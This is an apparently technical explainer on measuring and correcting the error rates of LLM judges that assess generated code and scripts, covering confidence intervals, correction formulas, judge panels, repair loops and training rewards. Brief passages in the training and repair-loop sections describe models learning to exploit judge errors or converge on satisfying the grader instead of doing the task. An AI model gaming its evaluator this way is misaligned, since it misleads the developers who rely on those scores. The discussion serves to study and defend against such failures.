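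The labelled scripts used to measure a judge have to be ones its designer has not seen, because a prompt tuned on them will look better than it is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems built around model judges rarely keep the data for tuning separate from the data for measuring.

### How many failing scripts to label

Suppose a judge accepts 8 of 100 failing scripts. The standard error of that 8% is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or 2.7 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 2.7% to 13.3%. If only one script in ten works and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the working ones, its precision, the share of accepted scripts that work, could be anywhere from 43% to 79% over that interval.

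The Wilson interval, which runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, is better than the symmetric one for a rate this close to zero. Arawjo's simulations are also evidence against using bootstrap intervals (computed by resampling the data many times) on fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 labels.

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many failing scripts, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 2,800. Working scripts don't help estimate this rate. If 90% of scripts work, a random sample needs about 1,000 scripts to include 100 failures.

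People can save effort by labeling a larger share of the scripts the judge rejected than of those it accepted, since more of the rejected ones will be failures. The counts then need to be scaled back up to the size of each group. For example, if a judge accepts 900 scripts and rejects 100, and people label 100 from each group, each labeled script from the accepted group counts as nine.

| | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
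|---|---|---|
| All scripts | 900 | 100 |
| Labelled scripts | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled scripts that work | 95 | 40 |
| Labelled scripts that fail | 5 | 60 |
| Estimated failures among all scripts | 45 | 60 |

Each accepted script in the sample represents nine, so the correct estimate of the false acceptance rate is 45/105, or 43%. The raw labels would give 5/65, or 8%. The same weighting lowers the false rejection rate from 30% to 4.5%. The 43% is very uncertain, with an interval of about 24% to 63%, because it depends on five scripts.

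Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, show how much the choice of sample affects kappa. Their company system turns questions about a telecom customer table into SQL queries. GPT-4o mini judged each query from the question, the table's structure, the query and the first ten rows of its result. Analysts noticed that it was rejecting good queries for bad reasons, so two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, mostly ones it had rejected. Kappa was 0.04 on this sample, hardly better than chance, and 0.42 on 200 queries drawn at random.

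In the first sample, the judge rejected 77% of the good queries and accepted 14% of the bad ones. These are not its usual error rates, but the sample helped show what had gone wrong. About two-thirds of the false rejections occurred because the judge treated only the codes A to D as valid. When the result contained others, such as "E" or "z", it failed the query for not excluding them. Hiding the result from the judge cut false rejections to 7% but raised false acceptances to 60%. Replacing the model worked much better, and Qwen3.6-27B reached a kappa of 0.94 on the random sample.

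Planting defects is an easy way to get failing scripts, but a judge's detection rate on them should be kept separate from its rate on models' own failed attempts. GPT-4-turbo caught far more of the defects Crupi and colleagues planted than of the failures models produced themselves. Planting is better for finding blind spots, as when Bakshi's judge gave full marks for a blizzard that had been removed.

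### Errors in the labels

When failures are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the false acceptance rate. For example, a judge might have a false acceptance rate of 8% and a false rejection rate of 10% on 1,000 scripts, of which 900 work. If people mislabel 3% of the scripts in each group, 27 working scripts are labeled as failures, along with 97 that really failed. The judge correctly accepts about 24 of the 27 and wrongly accepts about 8 of the 97, so its measured false acceptance rate is 32/124, or 26%.

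*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this, which requires knowing how often the labellers are wrong. The correction also assumes that, among scripts with the same true status, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. An ambiguous task breaks that assumption. If the labellers and the judge misread it in the same way, the judge will look better than it is.

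Rechecking the cases where judge and label disagree can expose bad labels. Liu and colleagues had four judges review 106 expert-written reference queries from BIRD, a public benchmark, and then examined all 65 that any judge had flagged. They found bugs in 27 of them, and an independent annotator confirmed 23. In one, the question gave a date in 1998 but the reference query searched for a date in 1997. Some cases where the judge and the label agree should also be rechecked, because otherwise nearly every correction will favour the judge.

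### Repeating the judge and changing what shouldn't matter

A repeatability test gives the judge identical evidence several times and counts how often the verdict changes. If a judge accepts a script on 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raises the acceptance rate for that script to 97%, which improves accuracy if the script works. But if the script fails and the judge accepts it on 70% of runs, the majority accepts it 78% of the time, so the verdict becomes more consistent but is wrong more often.

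So a judge can be stable without being accurate. In German legal reasoning, *BenGER* (2026) found that one model's repeated gradings were far more alike than the gradings of different people. Conversely, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), an early study that reran judges with different random seeds, found low reliability on a question-answering benchmark despite high accuracy.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for tests of this kind, built by researchers at the RAND Corporation. The tool takes a benchmark and a judge, and uses a language model to write altered versions of the benchmark's items. A person can accept, edit or reject these versions before the judge sees them. Extra spaces or blank lines, paraphrasing, and changes in length should not affect the verdict. A "label flip" rewrites a response so that the correct verdict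 is reversed. Other tests use exact copies, or edit the record of an agent's actions.

The four judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They judged school essays graded from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE) and responses to dangerous requests (FORTRESS and HarmBench). The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
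|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (average of three tests) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt judges more than wording changes do, but the results are mixed when exact copies are the baseline. With formatting changes, judges did 12 points worse than with exact copies on HarmBench and 5 points worse on FORTRESS, but the essay judges did slightly better. Paraphrasing lowered performance on FORTRESS by 26 points. Most tests used only about ten items, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

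The agent records are closer to judging scripts. Each judge saw 16 records edited to break a rule and 16 edited to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, accepted 5 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges accepted 2 each. Gemini wrongly rejected 4 compliant records, and the others rejected 1 each. The best panel of three judges had the same error rates as GPT-4o alone. The interval for the false acceptance rate runs from 14% to 56% for Opus and from 4% to 36% for GPT-4o. Sixteen violations are therefore too few to show which of the two is better.

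None of these items were scripts, but the same tests are easy to apply to them. An evaluator can reindent the code, save the chart at another size, or rerun the script so that the log has new timestamps, and then check whether the verdict changes. It also helps to log how each verdict was produced. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts unreadable answers, and how the software handles them, as part of a judge's reliability. If the software silently turns an unreadable answer into a "fail", it adds false rejections that are unrelated to the model's judgment.

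### Deriving the correction

Once an evaluator knows both error rates, they can correct the pass rate that the judge reports. As before, w is the base rate, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Let q be the share of scripts that the judge accepts. Accepted scripts are either working ones that it didn't reject or failing ones that it let through:

q = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)f

Collecting the terms in w gives q − f = w(1 − f − r), and therefore

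w = (q − f) / (1 − f − r)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires 1 − f − r to be above zero, which means the judge must be more likely to accept a working script than a failing one, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Collot and colleagues rank judges by the same quantity in their argument for balanced accuracy.

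SimuScene's video judge accepted 7.9% of bad scripts (f) and rejected 19.9% of good ones (r), so the denominator, 1 − f − r, is 0.722. If it accepts 60% of a new set of similar scripts, the estimated true pass rate is (0.60 − 0.079) / 0.722, or 72%. The judge's 60% is 12 points too low because it rejects many good scripts and accepts few bad ones.

The two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate w equals f / (f + r), which is 28% for this judge. The reported pass rate is too high when w is below that point and too low when w is above it. SimuScene's true pass rate of 35.8% was close to this point, which is why the judge's total looked so accurate there.

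If the judge accepts only 5% of the scripts, the formula gives an impossible pass rate of −4%. With f at 7.9%, the judge should accept about 8% of the scripts even if every one of them fails. For 200 scripts, that would be about 16 acceptances, and getting 10 instead could be chance. For 2,000 scripts, getting 100 instead of 158 would be very unlikely, so the false acceptance rate on these scripts must be lower than the one measured earlier. The sensible response is to label some of the new scripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* cuts off the interval at 0 and 100%, which is fine for chance results but can hide a mismatch between the two rates.

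### How certain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from three counts: the n scripts that only the judge has assessed, the m₀ failing scripts used to measure f and the m₁ working ones used to measure r. Its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − w)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + w² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (1 − f − r)²

*How to Correctly Report* adds small adjustments for limited samples. In its simulations, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

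Dividing by (1 − f − r)² makes the estimate less precise when the judge is poor. For the 72% estimate, with 500 scripts judged and 100 labelled scripts of each kind, the margin is 10 points either way. Judging more scripts, however many, would only reduce it to 8 points, because the uncertainty from the labelled scripts would remain.

Dividing the labels differently between failing and working scripts would reduce the margin from 10.0 to 9.3 points. The paper's rule is to make m₀/m₁ roughly (1/q − 1)√(f/r), which here means about 59 failing and 141 working scripts. That split is best for estimating the pass rate, but someone more worried about running bad scripts needs more failing scripts in the labelled set.

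The 200 labels may make the judge unnecessary. If they come from a random sample of the same scripts, the fraction that work is already an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. *How to Correctly Report* works out when the corrected estimate is more accurate than this count. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and even then it depends on the true pass rate. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chat answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

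A method called prediction-powered inference uses the labels and the verdicts together. It starts from the share of labelled scripts that work and then adjusts it:

estimate = labelled share + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other scripts − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

If the judge is more positive about the other scripts than about the labelled sample, the sample was probably a bit worse than average, and the estimate goes up. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and is close to zero for a useless judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples. Applying the paper's variance formulas to the running example, with 200 scripts chosen at random for labelling and 500 others, gives these margins.

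| Method | Estimate | Margin, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 60% | ±4.3 points |
| Labels alone | 72% | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 72% | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 72% | ±5.2 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Prediction-powered inference is the best choice here, though it improves on the labels alone by only one point. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth including when the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in this example is 0.44, so we should expect a gain of about this size.

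The older formula's one advantage is that it still works when the labelled scripts have a different pass rate from the new ones, as long as f and r stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work in that case, so its labels have to come from the scripts under evaluation.

### When error rates differ between authors

Applying one pair of error rates to every model's scripts avoids labeling more scripts when a new model comes out, but it can make comparisons badly wrong. Suppose two models both write working scripts 70% of the time. For model A, the judge has the error rates used above. Model B adds confident comments, and the judge is more lenient with it, so f is 15% and r is 12%. The judge accepts 58% of A's scripts and 66% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 81% for B, which widens the gap from 8 points to 11 even though the true pass rates are equal.

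In general, using A's rates for B produces an error of

[(1 − w)(f_B − f_A) − w(r_B − r_A)] / (1 − f_A − r_A)

where w is B's true pass rate. The weaker the judge, the smaller the denominator and the larger the error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe real case with multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. On biology questions, it accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3 12B's. It also accepted more than 60% of both models' wrong answers.

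| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Formula, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Formula, each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction made the error far worse. Its interval, from −49 to −19 points, would have looked conclusive. Using each model's own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, although its interval, from 6 to 24 points, narrowly excluded the true difference.

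Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − f − r separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were almost exactly equal on the mathematics questions, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind. Close comparisons therefore need labelled outputs from both models, even when the judge seems to treat them alike.

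High agreement with people doesn't solve this either. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because a precise judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system shows up as a significant difference.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

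Correcting for each judge's errors can also work for a panel of judges. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* on feedback about code, which is a different task from judging scripts. Fourteen models each repaired 366 faulty Python programs that students had written for 69 assignments, and wrote comments explaining the mistakes. All 14 then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. People labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 7.6% invalid. Labelling five of the six sets took about 200 hours.

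Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments and caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. The prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges more likely to accept them, though it also included a warning that they might be wrong. Most of the models are now old, and the newest are from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 generations.

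Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating each author model's true share of valid comments. The table gives each method's largest error across the six labelled models, except in the last row.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority of 14, original answers | 14.8 points |
| Majority of 14, after repairing answers | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four judges, after repairing answers | 2.8 points |
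| Regression, with five labelled sets | 1.2 points |

In 9.7% of cases, the software couldn't match a judge's answer to a comment, for example because the judge had misquoted the comment or invented a label such as "partially valid". The repairs loosened the matching and reduced this to 3.5%. Under the majority rule, a comment needed eight votes to count as valid, so a missing answer had the same effect as a vote against it. The veto rule counts only votes of "invalid", so missing answers affect it much less.

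Even so, the veto is poor at catching individual bad comments. It caught 30.9% of them, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Its pass rate was accurate mainly because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected comments were almost equal in number. About 94.4% of the comments it accepted were valid, only slightly more than the 92.4% among all comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught those without rejecting comments that every judge had accepted.

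The number four also came from the labelled data. On held-out models with the answers unrepaired, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

The regression uses the equation from the correction formula for every pair of author i and judge j:

q_ij = w_i(1 − r_j) + (1 − w_i)f_j

The 14 authors and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. A program searches for values of the unknowns that best reproduce the pass rates while staying close to what the labels show. With no labels, it counted the judges' leniency as good work and was off by 15.8 points. With one labelled set, it was as accurate as the best voting rule, and with five, its error fell to 1.2 points.

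That last figure isn't quite comparable with the veto's 2.8. Calibrating on five of the six sets left only one model to test on, so the "largest" error was that model's error, averaged over the possible splits. The largest of six errors will naturally be bigger. The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every author, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology example.

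The regression also needs the five labelled sets, which contain about 5,000 comments. Without any judge, labelling roughly 300 randomly chosen comments from the new model would give a typical error of about 1.2 points. The regression is worthwhile for a team that already has the labels and wants to assess many new models.

More recent models can show the same leniency. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna check pairs of English sentences where one is supposed to be more acceptable. When choosing between the sentences, the models agreed with the majority of human raters on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official answer most people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. A majority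 vote of the three models caught 11%. There were only 19 such pairs, and judging grammar is very different from judging code, but the agreement rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Who should get a vote

Liu and colleagues' results on database queries show when a panel of judges is worth using. They first paired the weak GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, which had a kappa of 0.63 on its own. Kappa fell to 0.57 when the panel rejected a query only if both judges rejected it, and to 0.07 when it rejected a query if either judge did. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger one was right about 142 of them, so adding the weaker judge's vote could hardly help.

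GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B disagreed on only 19 queries and split them 12 to 7. A panel of these two and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.73 by majority vote, barely above Qwen's 0.72 alone. When the panel decided only the queries on which all three models agreed, kappa rose to 0.79 and 10% of the queries were left for people. This is a reasonable way to use a panel, but the 0.79 covers only the queries it decided, which were probably easier. Requiring GPT-4o mini to agree as well raised kappa to 0.83 but left 71% of the queries for people.

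Liu and colleagues advise two checks before adding a judge: first that it beats chance on labelled examples, then how often each side is right when it disagrees with the other judges. If one judge is right much more often, the weaker one should be dropped. A roughly even count suggests that the disagreements are hard cases worth sending to a person. Unanimous approval still needs spot checks because judges often make the same errors.

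## Using verdicts to select, repair or train

How low each of a judge's error rates needs to be depends on how the verdict is used. Wrongly rejecting one working script in five is only a nuisance if another is easy to generate. But if the rejection goes back to the model as an instruction to change the script, the model could break a script that already worked.

### Comparing models

Judging errors matter least when the goal is to compare models, because a judge can misjudge many single scripts and still rank the models correctly. Periasami and colleagues had two judges, Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi-K2.6, score nine models' reproductions of charts and other images, and both judges produced the same ranking. Neither judge seems to have favoured its own family. With reasoning switched on for both models, Kimi-K2.5 scored higher than the largest Qwen model by 0.29 points out of 5 with the Qwen judge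 and by 0.31 with the Kimi judge.

A judge's errors can bias a comparison between models when its error rates differ from one model to another, as Fiedler found with biology questions. Which kind of error does more harm depends on how many scripts work. If most fail, differences in false acceptance matter more. When only 10% of a model's scripts work, one extra percentage point of false acceptance raises its reported pass rate by 0.9 points, while one extra point of false rejection lowers it by 0.1.

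### Retrying until the judge accepts

Many systems generate a script, show it to a judge and try again until the judge accepts one. Let p be the share of attempts that work, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. In each attempt, the judge accepts a working script, accepts a broken one or rejects the script.

- It works and the judge accepts it, with probability a = p(1 − r).
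- It fails and the judge accepts it, with probability b = (1 − p)f.
- The judge rejects it, with probability 1 − a − b, and the system tries again.

The chance that attempt k is the first one accepted, and that it works, is (1 − a − b)^(k − 1) × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives the chance of ending with a working script:

[a / (a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

The second bracket is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first bracket doesn't contain N. It is the precision of acceptance, with p as the base rate, so an accepted script works with probability

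p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

however many attempts the system is allowed. For SimuScene's video judge, with f at 7.9% and r at 19.9%, this limit is about 72% when a fifth of attempts work and 35% when one in twenty does.

| Attempts that work | Attempts allowed | Ends with a working script | Ends with a failing script | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 16.0% | 6.3% | 77.7% |
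| 20% | 5 | 51.5% | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| 20% | 20 | 71.3% | 28.1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.0% | 7.5% | 88.5% |
| 5% | 5 | 15.9% | 29.8% | 54.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 31.8% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

On the harder task, twenty attempts usually end with a failing script that the judge has approved. False acceptances do more harm here than false rejections, which mostly just lead to another attempt. At p = 5%, removing all false rejections would raise the limit from 35% to only 40%, while halving false acceptances would raise it to 52%.

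The derivation assumes independent attempts at one task, with the same p, f and r each time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misreads a task will often misread it again, and a judge that accepts the result once will probably accept it again.

### Why later attempts are worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests instead of a model judge. They let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

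They also modelled a mixture of easy and hard tasks. With values taken from Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of attempts at them work. The other 42% are hard, and 13% of attempts at them work. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt works 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

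If a wrong program does as much harm as a working one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice the benefit, only the first attempt is worth making. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real programs, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models when the harm was four times the benefit.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to tasks of varying difficulty and judges with correlated errors. It shows that false rejection can be the more harmful error when an agent has only one attempt. A coding agent solved 32.5% of a set of real software issues with a single attempt. Submitting only the patches that a judge model scored above a fixed threshold lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the judge rejected a good patch. Someone who would rather have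 no patch than a bad one might still want the filter. The best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

Asking more judges helps only if their errors differ enough. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it added almost nothing. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote was more likely than a single call to accept them.

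A system can also generate all its attempts first and submit the one with the highest score. The limit derived above then no longer applies, because the result depends on how reliable the highest scores are. On MATH-500, selecting by a score that combined many judges gave 86% to 93% correct, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) treats such methods more generally, relating their shortfall to the judge's trade-off between its two types of error and to how well the generator's attempts cover the good solutions.

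Iyengar also found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that most of its accepted ones are right, even though a larger share of its wrong programs pass. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's scripts may therefore be much too low for a stronger model's.

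### Telling a model to repair its script

In a repair loop, the model that wrote the script revises it using the judge's criticism. A false acceptance ends the loop while the script is still broken, and a false rejection causes the model to change a script that already works.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a simple formula for when revising helps. Let q be the share of scripts that already work, α the chance that a revision repairs a failing script, and β the chance that it breaks a working one. If the model revises every script, the share that works changes by

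(1 − q)α − qβ

so revising does harm once q exceeds α / (α + β). If the model revises only the scripts that a judge rejects, the change becomes

(1 − q)(1 − f)α − qrβ

The cost of false rejection therefore grows with the share of scripts that already work.

To measure β, they gave Qwen2.5-14B correct programs for 27 small tasks, five times each, and asked for a revision each time. The model was allowed to return the program unchanged.

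| What the model received with the correct program | Programs broken, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Current test report | 4 |
| Notice that no test result was available | 10 |
| Irrelevant text as long as a report | 17 |
| Failure report from an earlier, faulty version | 34 |

The outdated report acts as a detailed, believable false rejection, and it broke a quarter of the working programs. In one case, tested with a smaller Qwen model, the correct program shifted each letter of a message by 4 places, but the outdated report came from a version that shifted them by 12. The model changed the number back to 12 in all five runs. For Qwen2.5-14B, outdated and current reports differed by 22 points, with an interval from 9 to 37, so a false rejection can clearly damage working code, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

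Suppose SimuScene's video judge controlled such a loop, and revision broke a quarter of the working scripts that the judge wrongly rejected. If 89% of revisions to failing scripts succeeded, as they did for Qwen2.5-14B with current test reports, another round would fix more scripts than it broke until about 94% of the scripts worked. If only 10% succeeded, another round would break more than it fixed once about 65% worked.

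### Feedback from pictures

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence on the starting point. Two models each made 100 requested changes to drawings written in TikZ, a language for diagrams. A judge commented on each result and could ask for up to five rounds. People then rated how well each drawing followed its instruction.

One judge was a dummy that always replied, "The customization is not applied, please apply it." The weaker model, Qwen3-VL-30B, started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings and improved about as much with this reply as when it judged its own work. With real feedback from Gemini 3 Flash, it reached 33 to 36. Gemini started with about 75 perfect drawings, and the dummy's false rejections made its results worse. Its own visual feedback added only about two perfect drawings.

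Gemini benefited most from a signal to stop. It reached 85 perfect drawings with a judge that gave no written criticism and only measured how closely the result resembled drawings that people had rated as perfect. A user with a new task would have no such drawings to compare against.

The ordinary judges were too lenient to decide reliably when to stop the repair. When Gemini judged its own drawings from both code and pictures, 29% of those it accepted were not perfect. When Qwen judged its own, the share was between 65% and 72%, depending on the kind of judge. Reux and colleagues consider these false acceptances particularly harmful because they end the repair too early. They also read a sample of 138 revisions and found that feedback led to a perfect drawing only when it located the problem, specified what to change, covered every error and kept to the original instruction.

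Visual feedback also improved web pages in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, 2026), where a vision-language model's criticism of the rendered pages raised their measured quality by up to 17.8% over three rounds.

*SVRepair* (2026) reported a much smaller gain for repairing existing software, where visual feedback raised the number of solved cases from 169 to 172 out of 517. The system gave feedback in 162 cases and solved eight of them, compared with none without feedback. It must therefore have solved five fewer of the other 355 cases, which received no feedback. Differences between runs may be larger than the net gain of three.

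Too many rounds of repair can undo the improvement. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5.4 revised the code of user interfaces to match a target screenshot. The score rose by 2.15 points after two rounds, but after 15 it was 0.20 points below its starting value. One small change to a page can move or resize many other things on it. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) counted the newly defective elements after one round of repair by GPT-5.2. There were 14.6 per page when the model received feedback from screenshots, and about five when it received a structured list of differences from the target.

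### Keeping a version that worked

The simplest protection is to save every version. Gao and colleagues tested a system that kept the last program to pass an extra set of tests and rejected any revision that failed them. It preserved all 135 correct programs and repaired 93 faulty ones, while an ordinary loop preserved 122 and repaired 100. If a model judge replaces the tests and wrongly rejects a working script, the system never saves that script as a good version. Saving rejected versions as well makes it possible to recover the script later.

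A judge can still help decide when to stop. In 900 runs on small Python functions, a 7-billion-parameter coding model declared itself finished almost every time, and 29.5% of the programs it delivered were wrong. When a separate 14-billion-parameter model decided when to stop, only 4.6% of the accepted programs were wrong. The share of runs that ended with a correct, accepted program rose from 70.3% to 75.8%.

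*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that limits each kind of retry to three attempts and then restores the last good version. The paper warns that such a retry loop can converge on satisfying the grader instead of doing the task.

### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several scripts for the same task, a judge scores them, and training makes scripts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge's mistakes therefore affect the model's later scripts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes, including those by tests and answer-checking programs.

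If the judge's errors are random, a failing script earns an average reward of f and a working one earns 1 − r. Training compares scripts with each other, so only the difference between these rewards, 1 − f − r, affects what the model learns. The same quantity appears in the pass-rate correction. It is 0.72 for SimuScene's video judge and 0.23 for the judge that read only the code. Learning slows as the difference shrinks and stops when it reaches zero. If the difference is negative, the model learns to write scripts that fail.

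Even when 1 − f − r is the same, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In one code-generation experiment in the review, researchers flipped test results at random until 1 − f − r was 0.3. The trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. False rejections still do some harm. In another study, correcting an answer checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

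Judge errors that the model being trained can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. The model can learn to exploit such an error instead of doing the task, and training may then stall or collapse, even if the judge rarely made that error at the start. Not every false acceptance leads to this. Weak tests for the MBPP problems inflated the reward during training by about eight points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

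The review also cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These numbers are a poor guide to how accurate a judge of scripts must be, because most of the evidence in the review comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

A judge can also select the examples a model is trained to imitate. False acceptances put faulty scripts into the training data, while false rejections only discard good ones. Periasami and colleagues used their visual judge to filter a model's own reproductions of images and fine-tuned the model on those that passed. Qwen3.5-9B's average score rose from 1.60 to 1.86 out of 5, and the improvement held when independent evaluators scored the results.

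### SimuScene's training experiment

Wang and colleagues used both methods to train models that write physics animations. They first fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 scenarios whose scripts a visual judge had accepted. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with eight scripts per scenario. The reward followed the all-must-pass rule.

Three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V) voted on each video during training, and the majority verdict determined the reward. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged the final evaluation. One wrong verdict in training is therefore not enough to produce a reward, and two wrong verdicts raise the final score only if the evaluation judge makes the same mistake.

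They also tried a text-only reward, where the judge read the code but saw no video. This reward rose at least as high as the video reward during training, but the video reward produced better animations in the final evaluation. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is improving at its task. Wang and colleagues again attribute the worse result to the code judge's optimism, but its many false rejections may also have contributed.

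For the 7-billion-parameter model, people checked the results at each stage.

| Stage | Judge's pass rate | People's pass rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 9.7 points according to people and by 6.7 points according to the judge. If the gain had come mainly from fooling the judge, the judge's pass rate would have risen more than the people's, so these results rule out that explanation.

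The steady agreement is weaker evidence, because most scripts fail and a judge can agree with people on those while becoming easier to fool. However, the published figures allow a rough estimate of the error rates. The agreement figures must cover only the playable videos, since otherwise the judge would have rejected more working scripts than there were. If so, the judge's false acceptance rate was about 4% before reinforcement learning and 3% after. At both stages, roughly 80% of the scripts it accepted worked, and its false rejection rate was about 44%, more than twice the rate on DeepSeek-R1's videos.

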